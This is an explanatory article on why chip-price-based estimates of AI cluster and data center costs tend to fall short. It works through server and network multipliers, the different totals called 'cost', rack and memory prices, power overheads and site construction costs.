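# Why component-price estimates of AI infrastructure fall short of real costs

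## What a component-price estimate adds up, and which total it should match

An analyst makes a component-price estimate of cost by listing parts, multiplying each quantity by a unit price and adding the results. Many published figures for the cost of artificial intelligence (AI) are component-price estimates. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and they seldom publish what they spend. Outsiders can usually find or guess the number of chips more easily than the total cost, so they multiply that number by a price.

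Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes in *Estimation* how it estimates the cost of large clusters. It uses the publicly reported cost where there is one. Otherwise it multiplies the price of a chip by the number of chips, then by factors for the rest of the server and for the network between servers.

In *Cost Estimating Methods*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, calls this kind of estimate an engineering build-up. The GAO recommends it for products already in production, when the design has settled and the estimator has real cost data and a detailed parts list. Outsiders estimating the cost of an AI cluster rarely have either.

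The shortest version stops after one multiplication. Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. *GATE* (2025), a paper that models the economics of AI automation, puts the price of one H100 at approximately $30,000. The estimate is then:

100,000 chips × $30,000 per chip = $3.0 billion

That is the price of the chips and nothing else.

### From the chip to the site

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does most of the arithmetic in training. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. A server is a machine that holds several accelerators, commonly eight for the H100, along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and power supplies. A cluster is many servers connected by a fast network so they can train one model together. It also needs switches, storage and optical transceivers, which turn electrical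 signals into light for the longer cables.

Much of the electricity an AI cluster uses goes to equipment other than its AI chips. According to Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an H100 draws 700 watts and the other parts of its server draw about 575 watts per chip. Storage, switches and the rest of the cluster add roughly a tenth to that. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 150 megawatts (MW), more than twice the 70 MW that the chips draw by themselves.

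Those 150 MW are the cluster's IT power, the electrical capacity available to servers, network and storage. Facility power also includes the power used for cooling and lighting and the power lost in the electrical equipment. Engineers call the ratio of facility power to IT power the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for hyperscalers, companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large data centers, and 1.4 for most other operators. The example cluster would need 180 to 210 MW of facility power.

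Delivering that power from the grid to the chip takes a substation and further transformers to lower the voltage in steps, batteries to carry the load for a few minutes if the supply fails, and diesel generators to take over from the batteries (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024, *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*). The building also needs equipment to remove the heat. Epoch AI describes how, in modern sites, a liquid coolant absorbs heat at the server racks and transfers it to water, which releases it outdoors.

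A price per gigawatt depends on which kind of power it counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) quoted $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and Epoch AI's current figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Switching from server power to IT power accounts for nearly all of the drop, because IT power is about 1.14 times server power and $44 billion divided by 1.14 is $38.6 billion. Per gigawatt of facility power, Epoch AI gives about $30 billion for the same kind of site.

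### Four totals with one name

Writers use "the cost" for four different sums of money. The first is the up-front price of a cluster's chips, servers and network. The second is the cost of building the whole site, which adds land, buildings, power equipment and cooling. For an early stage of Stargate Abilene, a Texas data center that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI records $5.4 billion for IT hardware and $2.4 billion for everything else, or $7.8 billion in total. The third is the cost of a final training run, the run that produces the released model. It is much smaller because the hardware stays in use afterwards, so only a share of its price is counted toward the run. The fourth is the cost of developing a model, which covers all the computing behind it, including experiments and failed attempts, as well as research staff pay.

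These sums can differ widely, as they do for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy and that the final training run cost $40 million. The run took 90 to 100 days on about 20,000 chips, according to Patel and Nishball, and the machines were still worth a great deal when it ended. The $40 million is the amortized cost, which is the value the hardware lost during the run plus electricity. A better chip price would not close the twentyfold gap, because one figure is the price of the machines and the other is the cost of using them for a single run.

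Cottier and colleagues put the amortized hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of development cost in the four models they examined in this detail, and staff pay made up most of the rest, which implies a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million for GPT-4. They did not estimate the site's cost. In Epoch AI's current model, IT hardware is about two thirds of a site's capital cost. If that split also held for GPT-4's cluster, which is a guess, the site would have cost about $1.2 billion.

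| Total | What it covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Building the whole site | Cluster, land, buildings, power equipment, cooling | about $1.2 billion (extrapolated from Epoch AI's current split) |
| Buying the cluster | Chips, servers, network | $800 million (Cottier and colleagues) |
| Developing the model | All computing, plus research staff | about $140–190 million (implied by Cottier and colleagues' shares) |
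| Final training run | Hardware value used up during the run, plus electricity | $40 million (Cottier and colleagues) |

These are historical figures. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of the complete Stargate Abilene at $32 billion, with more than 250 times the computing power of GPT-4's cluster. The ratios also vary. Cottier and colleagues find that purchase cost is ten to a hundred times amortized cost, depending on when a run starts and how long it lasts.

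Public remarks about cost seldom make clear which total is being discussed. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, he answered, "It's more than that." The research firm Creative Strategies notes in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* that Altman did not explain the math, and that renting 30,000 chips at $3 an hour for 50 days would alone cost $108 million. Altman's answer is consistent with a development cost of $140 million to $190 million, and it does not contradict an estimate of $40 million for the amortized cost of the final training run.

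The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) from the Chinese developer DeepSeek gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report states that this excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to measure its effect. Investors nonetheless compared the figure with the $100 million or more that American executives had mentioned, and Creative Strategies describes a panic. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* says the wider public also overlooked the stated limits. The training cluster's 2,048 chips alone would cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers available to DeepSeek had cost about $1.6 billion, though DeepSeek shared them with an affiliated trading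 firm and used them for much more than this model.

Specialists also make mistakes about what a total includes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9 times a year from 2019 to 2025, while Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew 2.4 times a year. The paper attributes the gap to training runs lengthening by about 1.4 times a year and research staff becoming more expensive. Longer runs do raise the amortized cost, since each one uses up more of the cluster's value, and 1.9 times 1.4 is already more than 2.4. But staff pay cannot explain any of the gap, because the 2.4 figure covers only hardware and electricity for the final run. Cottier and colleagues counted staff for only four models, in a separate calculation.

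### Why the errors lean low

Every item in a build-up estimate adds cost, so leaving one out always lowers the total. GAO lists accidental omission as a drawback of the method. Outsiders are especially likely to omit items because companies announce how many chips they have bought but rarely mention switches, transformers or interest.

Even a careful estimate like that of Cottier and colleagues leaves out the site beyond the cluster, the purchase of training data, and interest on any loan for the hardware. They are 90 percent confident that the true purchase cost of a GPU cluster lies between half and twice their estimate. They obtained this range by varying the inputs of their formula, such as the price of a chip and the share of a server's price that goes to other parts, so the range doesn't account for costs missing from the formula, however large. Anyone using a purchase estimate as the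 cost of a site has to move the whole range upward first.

An estimator can also set prices or quantities too high. GAO tells reviewers to ask whether an estimate allowed for quantity discounts, which make a large difference for H100s. SemiAnalysis puts a hyperscaler's full cost for one H100 server, with its share of storage and networking, at $250,000. That is about $31,000 for each of the eight chips, or $3.1 billion for 100,000. An estimator who starts from $30,000 for the bare chip and adds the allowances for servers and network that Cottier and colleagues use will reach about $6 billion, nearly double. Counting only the chips at $30,000 each gives $3.0 billion, which is within five percent of the hyperscaler's cost, but only by luck, because it omits most of the parts and overprices the chips.

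Other buyers pay more, and the price also depends on the date. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball estimated that the servers alone for a cluster of this size cost more than $4 billion. Large orders do not always lower prices. *GATE* assumes that when worldwide spending on AI chips rises, each unit of computing costs more because suppliers cannot expand quickly.

Double counting can also push an estimate up. A server price normally includes the chips, so adding them separately counts them twice. GAO's *The Four Characteristics of a Reliable Cost Estimate* calls for cost elements that are "neither omitted nor double-counted". Leaving out discounts and tax abatements also raises the estimate. So a chip-only figure will usually fall short of the cost of a site, while an estimate with many lines, all at list price, may well exceed it.

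### Reading a published figure

Four questions settle most of what a reader needs to know about a cost figure.

1. Which total is it: the cluster, the whole site, the final training run, or the development of the model? For a price per gigawatt, the reader also needs to know whether the power is server, IT or facility power.
2. Which prices did the estimator use? A list price, a large buyer's negotiated price, a manufacturing cost and a cloud rental rate can differ severalfold. Rental rates gave Cottier and colleagues results about twice as high, on average, as their calculation from purchase prices.
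3. Which year do the prices come from? Nvidia's A100, the chip behind GPT-4, sold for $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022.
4. What did the estimator leave out? The usual candidates are buildings, power equipment, interest, staff, experiments and failed runs.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, puts the capital cost of a 100,000-GPU cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion. The low end equals the price of 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, without servers or networking, and the high end leaves room for both. Even $5 billion is too little for a cluster of newer chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that the full cost of one 72-chip rack of Nvidia's GB200 system is about $3.9 million for a hyperscaler. That is about $54,000 per chip, or $5.4 billion for 100,000 chips.

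The $3.0 billion in the worked example covers only part of the cost of buying the cluster. It uses the small-quantity price of a chip from 2022 and leaves out the rest of the server and the entire network.

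## Getting from chip prices to the price of a working cluster

The $3.0 billion in the worked example covers only the 100,000 chips. It leaves out the other parts inside each server and the parts that connect the servers.

### Inside the server

*AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) goes through the parts list that a small cloud company would have received from a server maker in late 2024. The server held eight H100s, near-top-of-the-line Intel processors, two terabytes of working memory, 30 terabytes of flash storage, a network card for each GPU, and two BlueField-3 cards, which take network management off the main processors. It cost about $270,000, or $33,750 per GPU.

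Training puts little load on the main processors, so Patel and Nishball recommend a mid-level processor, half the memory and an ordinary network card in place of the BlueFields. These changes saved $13,600 per server, about 5 percent. Memory was then only the fourth most expensive part of the machine.

The eight GPUs exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, which the server's price includes. Data for other servers goes through the network cards.

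### The network between servers

An H100 cluster has three networks. The frontend network connects servers to storage and the internet. A slow management network lets operators monitor machines and reinstall their software. The backend network carries traffic between GPUs in different servers. It must handle every GPU sending at once, because training repeatedly pauses while the GPUs combine their results.

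The backend is a tree of switches, devices that pass data between the cables plugged into their ports. Servers connect to leaf switches, and spine switches connect the leaves. In Nvidia's reference design for 1,024 H100s, each group of 32 servers has eight leaf switches, one for each GPU position, so the first GPUs of all 32 servers connect to the same leaf. The cluster uses 32 leaves and 16 spines in total.

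The number of ports on a switch limits how many GPUs such a tree can connect. Suppose each switch has *k* ports and the designer wants every GPU to be able to send at full speed. A leaf then gives half its ports to GPUs and half to cables going up, one to each of *k*/2 spines. Each spine has *k* ports, so it can reach *k* leaves. Two layers therefore connect at most *k* × *k*/2 GPUs. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, give the general rule for *L* layers:

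maximum GPUs = 2 × (*k*/2)^*L*

With 64-port switches, a two-layer network can connect up to 2,048 GPUs and a three-layer network up to 65,536. The third layer is expensive because it raises the hardware needed per GPU from three switch ports and two cables to five ports and three cables.

Cable prices vary far more than switch prices. Hedgehog's *Network CapEx Is the Smallest Line on Your AI Cluster BOM*, a networking vendor's guide to 2026 prices, lists a plain copper cable for 800 gigabits per second at $35 to $50, but it works only up to two meters. Copper with signal-boosting chips at each end costs $80 to $120 and reaches seven meters. Longer links need optical fiber with a transceiver at each end, and short-range transceivers cost $1,100 to $1,750 each. Hedgehog's example cluster of 1,024 GPUs needs $67,000 of cabling if the building can support 32 dense racks, and $637,000 if the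 machines must be spread across 64.

At these prices, switches and transceivers for the 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion, excluding fiber, the frontend and management networks, and network software. Each GPU sends 400 gigabits per second, half of what a current port carries, so a 64-port switch has 128 ports at that speed and three layers of switches are more than enough. Each GPU then uses two and a half full ports and three transceivers. Nvidia's switches cost about $1,500 per port, which gives $3,750 per GPU for switches, and the transceivers add $3,300 to $5,250. Switches built to an open design cost about $600 per port and would reduce the total by more than $0.2 billion.

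Builders can also save money by reducing bandwidth between distant servers. Meta built a cluster of about 24,000 H100s with only a seventh of full bandwidth between its pods, according to Patel and Nishball. For small clusters, they recommend only halving the bandwidth, which together with a layout that uses more copper cuts the backend network's cost by 31.6 percent.

Very large clusters split each GPU's connection between parallel networks. Each of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs sends 1.6 terabits per second, and Chu and colleagues calculate that a three-layer network of Nvidia's 2026 InfiniBand switches can connect only 93,312 of them at that speed. Splitting each connection in two doubles the number of ports per switch and raises the limit to 746,496. Chu and colleagues expect most Vera Rubin clusters on InfiniBand to use two parallel networks.

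### Three multipliers in place of a parts list

Outsiders seldom know how many layers a cluster has or how long its cables are. Epoch AI therefore uses fixed multipliers:

hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The 1.64 turns the price of chips into the price of servers, the 1.23 adds the network between servers, and the 0.85 takes off 15 percent for bulk discounts. For the running example:

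| Step | Multiplier | Per chip | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | none | $30,000 | $3.00 billion |
| Servers | 1.64 | $49,200 | $4.92 billion |
| Cluster | 1.23 | $60,500 | $6.05 billion |
| After discount | 0.85 | $51,400 | $5.14 billion |

The three factors multiply to 1.71, so the servers and network add 71 percent to the chip price even after the discount.

Cottier and colleagues derived the 1.64 factor by dividing the price of a DGX, Nvidia's own-brand server, by the price of eight of the GPUs inside it. They could do this for only three chips, and got 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. They applied the mean to every other chip, including the H100 and Google's TPUs, although the three chips behind it came out between 2016 and 2020. The DGX is also the wrong product for the purpose, as they acknowledge, since large buyers tend to build their own servers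 around Nvidia's HGX boards. They used DGX prices because they found very little information on what HGX servers cost.

The H100 is an exception to the pattern. At the small-quantity price of $30,000 each, eight chips cost $240,000, and an eight-chip server cost $270,000 in late 2024, only 1.13 times as much. By August 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, a hyperscaler was paying about $190,000 per server, less than the chips alone would cost at the small-quantity price.

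The 1.23 multiplier has an even narrower basis. It comes from one hardware analyst's estimate, unpublished at the time, for Nvidia's reference architecture for a large H100 cluster. The analyst estimated that the network between servers accounts for 19 percent of the total cost, and 1 divided by 0.81 is 1.23. A second expert gave Cottier and colleagues a range of 10 to 20 percent for A100 clusters.

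The same estimate raises the network's share from 19 percent to 20 percent for clusters of 4,096 GPUs or more, because they need a third switch layer. That rise is surprisingly small. At Hedgehog's prices, the extra ports and transceivers would make a full-speed network nearly 60 percent more expensive per GPU, which would lift the share to about 27 percent. Either much of the 19 percent pays for things that a third layer doesn't affect, or the estimate is too low for big clusters that keep full speed throughout.

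Other evidence suggests that the 1.23 multiplier is too high for small clusters. Patel and Nishball estimate that a 1,024-GPU cluster costs a total of $318,000 per server with Nvidia's reference design and $283,000 with their own cheaper design, excluding storage. The network and other shared equipment account for 15 percent of the first total and 9 percent of the second. For the example cluster, the 1.23 multiplier adds $1.13 billion, somewhat more than the rough estimate of $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion from part prices.

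The 0.85 comes from fitting the formula to reported costs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which uses the same formula, explains that a 15 percent discount best matched the gap between its estimates and the costs that owners had reported, and also agreed with a few public statements about discounts. Most of the reported costs came from public-sector systems, and the paper warns that 0.85 probably overestimates what the largest buyers pay. Because the number was fitted, it also compensates for any error in the other two. If the 1.64 is too high, part of the apparent discount corrects for that.

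Estimates also depend on the chip price they start from. Cottier and colleagues take the earliest known price of a chip, whereas *Trends in AI Supercomputers* takes the latest one from before the cluster began operating. Google does not sell TPUs, so they have no sale price. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to make and that a comparable GPU would have sold for about $12,100. They take the geometric mean, roughly $5,200, and multiply it by 1.64 and 1.23, as they do for GPUs.

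*Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a 90 percent confidence range of about a factor of three either way, which is $1.7 billion to $15 billion for the example. The formula was built to compare hundreds of clusters over several years, where errors on single systems partly cancel. For one cluster, a quoted server price is a much better starting point. Cottier and colleagues use one where they have it, dividing it by the number of GPUs and multiplying only by 1.23, without the 1.64 factor.

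### Prices by the rack

The unit being priced has since changed from the server to the rack. Nvidia ships most of its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in a rack called the NVL72 that works as a single machine. It holds 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and nine trays of NVLink switches, which let all 72 GPUs exchange data as quickly as the eight in an older server did. The GB200 and GB300 are successive Blackwell versions of the rack, and Vera Rubin is the next generation.

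The price of such a rack already includes the processors, memory, network cards and NVLink switches, which are the parts that the 1.64 stands for. It normally leaves out the leaf and spine switches and the shared storage. But published figures draw the line in different places:

| System | Price per rack | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | $3.1 million | Rack, bought by a hyperscaler (SemiAnalysis) |
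| GB200 NVL72 | $3.9 million | Rack, network, storage and other items (SemiAnalysis) |
| GB200 NVL72 | $5.9 million | $3.4 million of computing hardware and $2.5 million of physical infrastructure (Bernstein) |
| GB300 NVL72 | just under $5.0 million | Rack, in a small order (Data Gravity) |
| GB300 NVL72 | $5.7 million | Rack installed in an existing site, without core switches or storage (Data Gravity) |
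| Vera Rubin NVL72 | $7.8 million | Parts list (Morgan Stanley) |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | $9.1 million | Parts list at forecast 2027 memory prices, with some switches and storage (Bernstein) |

The GB300 prices come from *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) in Data Gravity, a newsletter on a venture capital firm's website. Its writers saw actual purchase orders and altered the figures slightly to hide the buyer. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports the brokerage Bernstein's figure of $5.9 million. That figure includes a share of the building and its power equipment, so adding site costs to it would count them twice.

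Suppose an analyst wants the cost of a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips, which fill 1,389 racks, and finds a price of $3.1 million per rack. If the analyst divides that by 72, mistakes the resulting $43,000 for a chip price and puts it through the whole formula, the estimate is $7.4 billion. That is $2 billion more than SemiAnalysis's all-in price of $5.4 billion, and nearly all of the excess comes from counting the processors, memory and NVLink twice. Treating $3.1 million per rack as the price of the finished cluster gives $4.3 billion, which leaves out $1.1 billion of network and storage. Multiplying the rack price by 1.23 alone, following Cottier and colleagues' rule for server prices, gives $5.3 billion.

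The formula works better when it starts from the price of the bare GPU module, but few buyers see that price. Data Gravity estimates that the 72 modules in a GB300 rack account for about $3.4 million of its $5.0 million price, so the rack costs about 1.5 times as much as its modules. Power supplies, cooling plates, cabling, steel and assembly make up less than 8 percent of the rack's price.

### What the parts of a 2026 rack cost

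Bernstein priced a Vera Rubin rack part by part in June 2026. These are its figures as given by 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*:

| Part | Cost per rack | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs at about $55,000 | $3.96 million | 44% |
| Flash storage attached to the rack | $1.28 million | 14% |
| Network, including NVLink | $1.27 million | 14% |
| High-bandwidth memory for the GPUs | $1.09 million | 12% |
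| Memory for the processors | $0.80 million | 9% |
| 36 Vera processors | $0.18 million | 2% |
| Cooling | $0.16 million | 2% |
| Power supply | $0.15 million | 2% |
| Not itemized | $0.2 million | 2% |
| Total | $9.1 million | |

The GPU and memory lines may count the same memory twice. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips in the same package as the GPU, and customers buy the two together. If $55,000 is the price of the finished package, it already includes the HBM, and removing the separate HBM line lowers the cost of the rack to about $8.0 million. If $55,000 is the price without memory, the total does not change.

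The network line is mostly for NVLink switches, cables and a backplane inside the rack, but about $200,000 of it is for Spectrum-X switches, which belong to the network between racks. Multiplying $9.1 million by 1.23 would therefore count part of that network twice.

The rack costs 1.8 to 2.3 times as much as its GPUs, depending on how one treats the HBM. The ratio is 1.5 for the GB300 and about 1.1 for an H100 server in 2024. No single multiplier fits all three, and the 1.64 multiplier falls within their range but matches none of them.

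Storage accounts for much of the increase, but older estimates barely mention it, and the formula has no separate term for it. Epoch AI's 2026 model of a one-gigawatt site counts everything in SemiAnalysis's cluster price beyond the servers as networking, so its total includes storage but mislabels it. Storage was a modest part of the cost of an H100 cluster. For 1,024 GPUs, Patel and Nishball advised starting with two petabytes of shared storage on at least eight storage servers, and most of that cost was the software license. In Bernstein's estimate for a Vera Rubin rack, the flash alone comes to nearly $18,000 per GPU.

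### The memory shortage

Flash costs so much in that rack partly because flash prices rose about elevenfold between April 2023 and May 2026, according to Bernstein. Working memory became scarce too. *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* (Zafar, 2026) reproduces Morgan Stanley's parts lists, which put memory at $374,000 in a GB300 rack and $2.0 million in a Vera Rubin rack. Memory's share of the total rose from about 9 percent to 26 percent, and memory accounted for more than 40 percent of the increase in the rack's price. Higher memory prices explain only part of this, since Nvidia also tripled the maximum memory per processor.

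Analysts disagreed about who would pay for increases in memory prices. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues put the market contract price of LPDDR5, the type of memory that Nvidia's processors use, at $10.63 per gigabyte. They assumed that Nvidia paid only $6.77 because it buys memory directly in very large volumes, and they expected its long-term contracts to shield customers from price spikes. AMD's rival Helios rack looked more exposed because it holds about twice as much memory, and the companies that assemble it have to buy half of that memory themselves at market prices.

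By June, Bernstein expected Nvidia to pass the increases on. It said the $7.8 million estimate relied on "stale memory prices" and forecast that the newest generation of HBM would rise from about $16.60 per gigabyte to $53 in 2027. A Vera Rubin rack holds roughly 20,700 gigabytes of HBM, so that increase alone would add $0.75 million per rack. Bernstein's forecast is bullish; two months later, Bank of America put the HBM for Nvidia's following generation at $19.76 per gigabyte, according to 中华网's *英伟达Kyber机柜显露真容 内存总量飙升至340.4TB 造价或高达4160万美元* (2026).

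The same article gives the Swiss bank UBS's estimates of what the modules cost to make. A Vera processor with its memory costs $20,059, all but $704 of which is for the memory. A Rubin GPU costs $9,247, memory included, about a sixth of the $55,000 that Bernstein gives as its selling price. Adding processors at cost to GPUs at their selling price gives a total that matches neither what Nvidia spends nor what its customers pay.

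The shortage affects H100 servers less because they hold less memory for their price. At the same $10.63 per gigabyte, the two terabytes in a standard server would cost about $21,000. If the price doubled again, the example cluster would cost $0.27 billion more, about 5 percent of the formula's $5.14 billion.

快科技's *内存太贵顶不住了！英伟达Rubin大砍配置* (2026) reported in July that Nvidia was responding to high memory prices by halving the memory modules in its Vera Rubin rack from 192 to 96 gigabytes. The brokerage GF Securities thinks the cuts could lower the associated costs by nearly 50 percent, according to TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026). Based on Bernstein's parts list, which was seven weeks old at the time, halving the processors' memory would save about $0.4 million per rack.

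## Adding power supply, cooling, buildings and land

The formula's $5.14 billion covers 100,000 H100s in working, networked servers. The owner also needs a site that can power and cool them. Builders price such sites by the megawatt, so the next step of the estimate converts the number of chips into megawatts, and megawatts into dollars.

### From chips to megawatts

Epoch AI uses three multiplications:

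server power = chips × watts per chip × server overhead

IT power = server power × 1.14

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The server overhead is a server's power divided by the power of its chips. For the H100, that is 1,275 watts per chip divided by 700, or 1.82. The factor of 1.14 covers switches, storage and management machines outside the servers.

| Step | Factor | Watts per H100 | 100,000 H100s |
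|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | none | 700 | 70 MW |
| Servers | 1.82 | 1,275 | 127 MW |
| All IT equipment | 1.14 | 1,450 | 145 MW |
| Whole facility at a PUE of 1.2 | 1.2 | 1,740 | 174 MW |
| Whole facility at a PUE of 1.4 | 1.4 | 2,030 | 203 MW |

Counting only the servers gives 127 MW, which is too low for the site's IT power. The 145 MW figure is close to the 150 MW that Patel and Nishball estimated for a cluster of this size.

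The evidence for these factors is limited. Epoch AI takes the 1.14 from Nvidia's reference design for a cluster of GB200 racks and from expert advice, and applies it to every kind of chip. For the GB200, Epoch AI calculates a server overhead of 1.53. This is lower than the H100's because each newer chip draws more power, about 1,200 watts, and the power draw of the rest of the server has not grown in proportion. With a PUE of 1.4, the three factors multiply to 2.44, so the chips account for only 41 percent of such a site's power capacity.

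Of the three factors, builders have the most control over the PUE. Analysys Mason (2026), a consultancy, gives 1.3 to 1.5 for efficient air-cooled sites and about 1.1 to 1.2 for the newest designs. Epoch AI finds that facility power is 20 to 50 percent above IT power across 99 sites it tracks. A lower PUE matters most where the utility caps a site's power. With 200 MW, a site can run about 98,000 H100s at a PUE of 1.4 and about 115,000 at a PUE of 1.2. McKinsey's *Beyond compute* makes the same argument for efficient power equipment, since every megawatt saved from conversion losses can go to computing.

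A builder has to size the equipment for a hot day with every chip busy, so the calculation needs the peak PUE, which is usually higher than the yearly average that operators publish. Google's average was 1.09 in 2025. For most other operators, Epoch AI uses 1.4, the mean of the Uptime Institute's 1.44 and SemiAnalysis's 1.35. If those are yearly averages, as PUE figures normally are, 1.4 is a little low for a peak. Average consumption at the tracked sites is typically only 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which lowers the electricity bill, but the owner still needs a substation large enough for the peak.

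Outsiders can also estimate a site's IT power, and from that its number of chips, by looking at its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans visible in satellite images and estimates how much heat they can remove. At a Google site in Nebraska, this method gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Where Epoch AI has another reference value, its estimates fall between 77 and 118 percent of that value. The method can fail badly if someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook a row of air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Because the cost estimate is the power multiplied by a fixed price, any percentage error in the power produces the same percentage error in the cost.

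### From megawatts to dollars

Epoch AI puts the construction of a site at $12 million per megawatt of IT power, including land and utility connections. For the example cluster that makes:

145 MW × $12 million per MW = $1.7 billion

The total rises to about $6.9 billion, or 2.3 times the price of the chips. Calculating the site cost from the 127 MW of server power instead would give $1.5 billion, for a total of $6.7 billion.

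Epoch AI gets its $12 million by averaging a construction cost index from the consultancy Turner & Townsend across the major US markets and adding 7 to 10 percent for liquid cooling. It then adds the cost of substations, fiber cable and land. The model is for a site with one gigawatt of IT power, and its costs do not scale in strict proportion to size, so the price may not be exactly right for a site a seventh as large.

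Other benchmarks are close to Epoch AI's. The consultancy briefing *The economics behind data center growth* (CRA, 2025) also uses about $12 million per megawatt for a hyperscale data center, and the *Global market report* from Gleeds, a construction cost consultancy, gives $9.5 million to $12 million for Madrid in January 2025. Costs differ a good deal between countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW data center costs about $4 billion to build in the United States and $2.4 billion in China, or $10 million and $6 million per megawatt. Some of that saving disappears if the data center uses Chinese chips, which draw more power for the same amount of computing. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* likewise finds that the main disadvantages of the United States compared with the United Arab Emirates are higher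 building costs and permitting delays, although energy is cheaper in the United States.

It is usually unclear whether these benchmarks are per megawatt of IT power or of facility power. If the $12 million were per megawatt of facility power, the example site would cost $2.1 billion at a PUE of 1.2, about $0.35 billion more than estimated above.

The cost of a site depends on how much power the chips need, not on what the owner paid for them. Each H100 needs about 1,450 watts of IT power, which adds about $17,400 to the cost of the site whether the chip cost $30,000 or much less. A discount on hardware therefore makes the site a larger share of the total. SemiAnalysis estimates that a hyperscaler would pay $3.1 billion for this cluster, which would make the $1.7 billion site 36 percent of a $4.9 billion project. At the formula's cluster price of $5.14 billion, the site is 25 percent of the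 total.

### What the site money buys

Bernstein estimated in October 2025 that data center capacity costs $35 billion per gigawatt, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Physical infrastructure accounts for $2.5 million of the estimated $5.9 million per rack, or 42 percent.

| Item | Purpose | Share of total | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators and turbines | Backup power, and main power where a site makes its own | 6% | $2.1 billion |
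| Transformers | Lower the voltage of the incoming supply | 5% | $1.8 billion |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | Batteries that carry the load until the generators start | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Cooling | Air and liquid systems | 4% | $1.4 billion |
| Rest of the site | Presumably switchgear, wiring, buildings, land and labor | 23% | $8.2 billion |
| Whole site | | 42% | $14.8 billion |

Backup power requires a lot of equipment. Plans for one site that Amazon is building for the AI developer Anthropic include 238 diesel generators, according to Epoch AI. Some of the largest new sites save money by installing far less backup power than they would need to run at full load.

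The builder chooses between two main cooling designs. A water-cooled chiller moves the heat into a second loop of water, some of which evaporates in a cooling tower. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its coils, which saves water but usually takes more electricity. Racks of Nvidia's current chips need liquid cooling because they draw more than 100 kilowatts each, about ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack. H100 servers can be cooled with air, so the owner of the example cluster could avoid the 7 to 10 percent premium for liquid cooling but would probably have a higher PUE.

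Although the building is a simple structure, it can be worthless if it is designed for the wrong power density. Ontiveros and colleagues describe how Meta demolished a half-built data center because its old design could not supply enough power to each rack, then replaced it with a new design. A component-price estimate would omit the money spent on the first building.

Land adds little to the cost. The Stargate site in Abilene covers 875 acres for a planned 1.2 GW, about 0.7 acres per megawatt. At that ratio, the example site would need about 130 acres. Even at $250,000 an acre, the land would cost about $32 million, 2 percent of the site's cost.

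Prices of several of these items were rising in 2026. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) lists land, labor, transformers and permitting, and cites a Michigan campus whose announced cost rose from $7 billion to $16 billion. Developers often change what they plan to build between announcements, so the increase does not measure inflation alone.

### Power plants on the site

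All of this assumes that a utility can deliver electricity when the building is ready, and often it can't. According to CRA, a utility has much less reason to hurry than a hyperscaler because it earns a return on equity of roughly 10 percent, a fraction of what a hyperscaler typically earns on its spending.

Many developers build their own power plants, usually burning natural gas, which is relatively cheap. Gas plants can run all day and are fairly quick to build, but CRA reported in September 2025 that the wait for a gas turbine was several years. Diesel generators cannot replace gas plants for long in the United States, because a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces heavier permitting under the Clean Air Act. Epoch AI calculates that roughly a gigawatt of diesel generators might reach that limit in a few hours.

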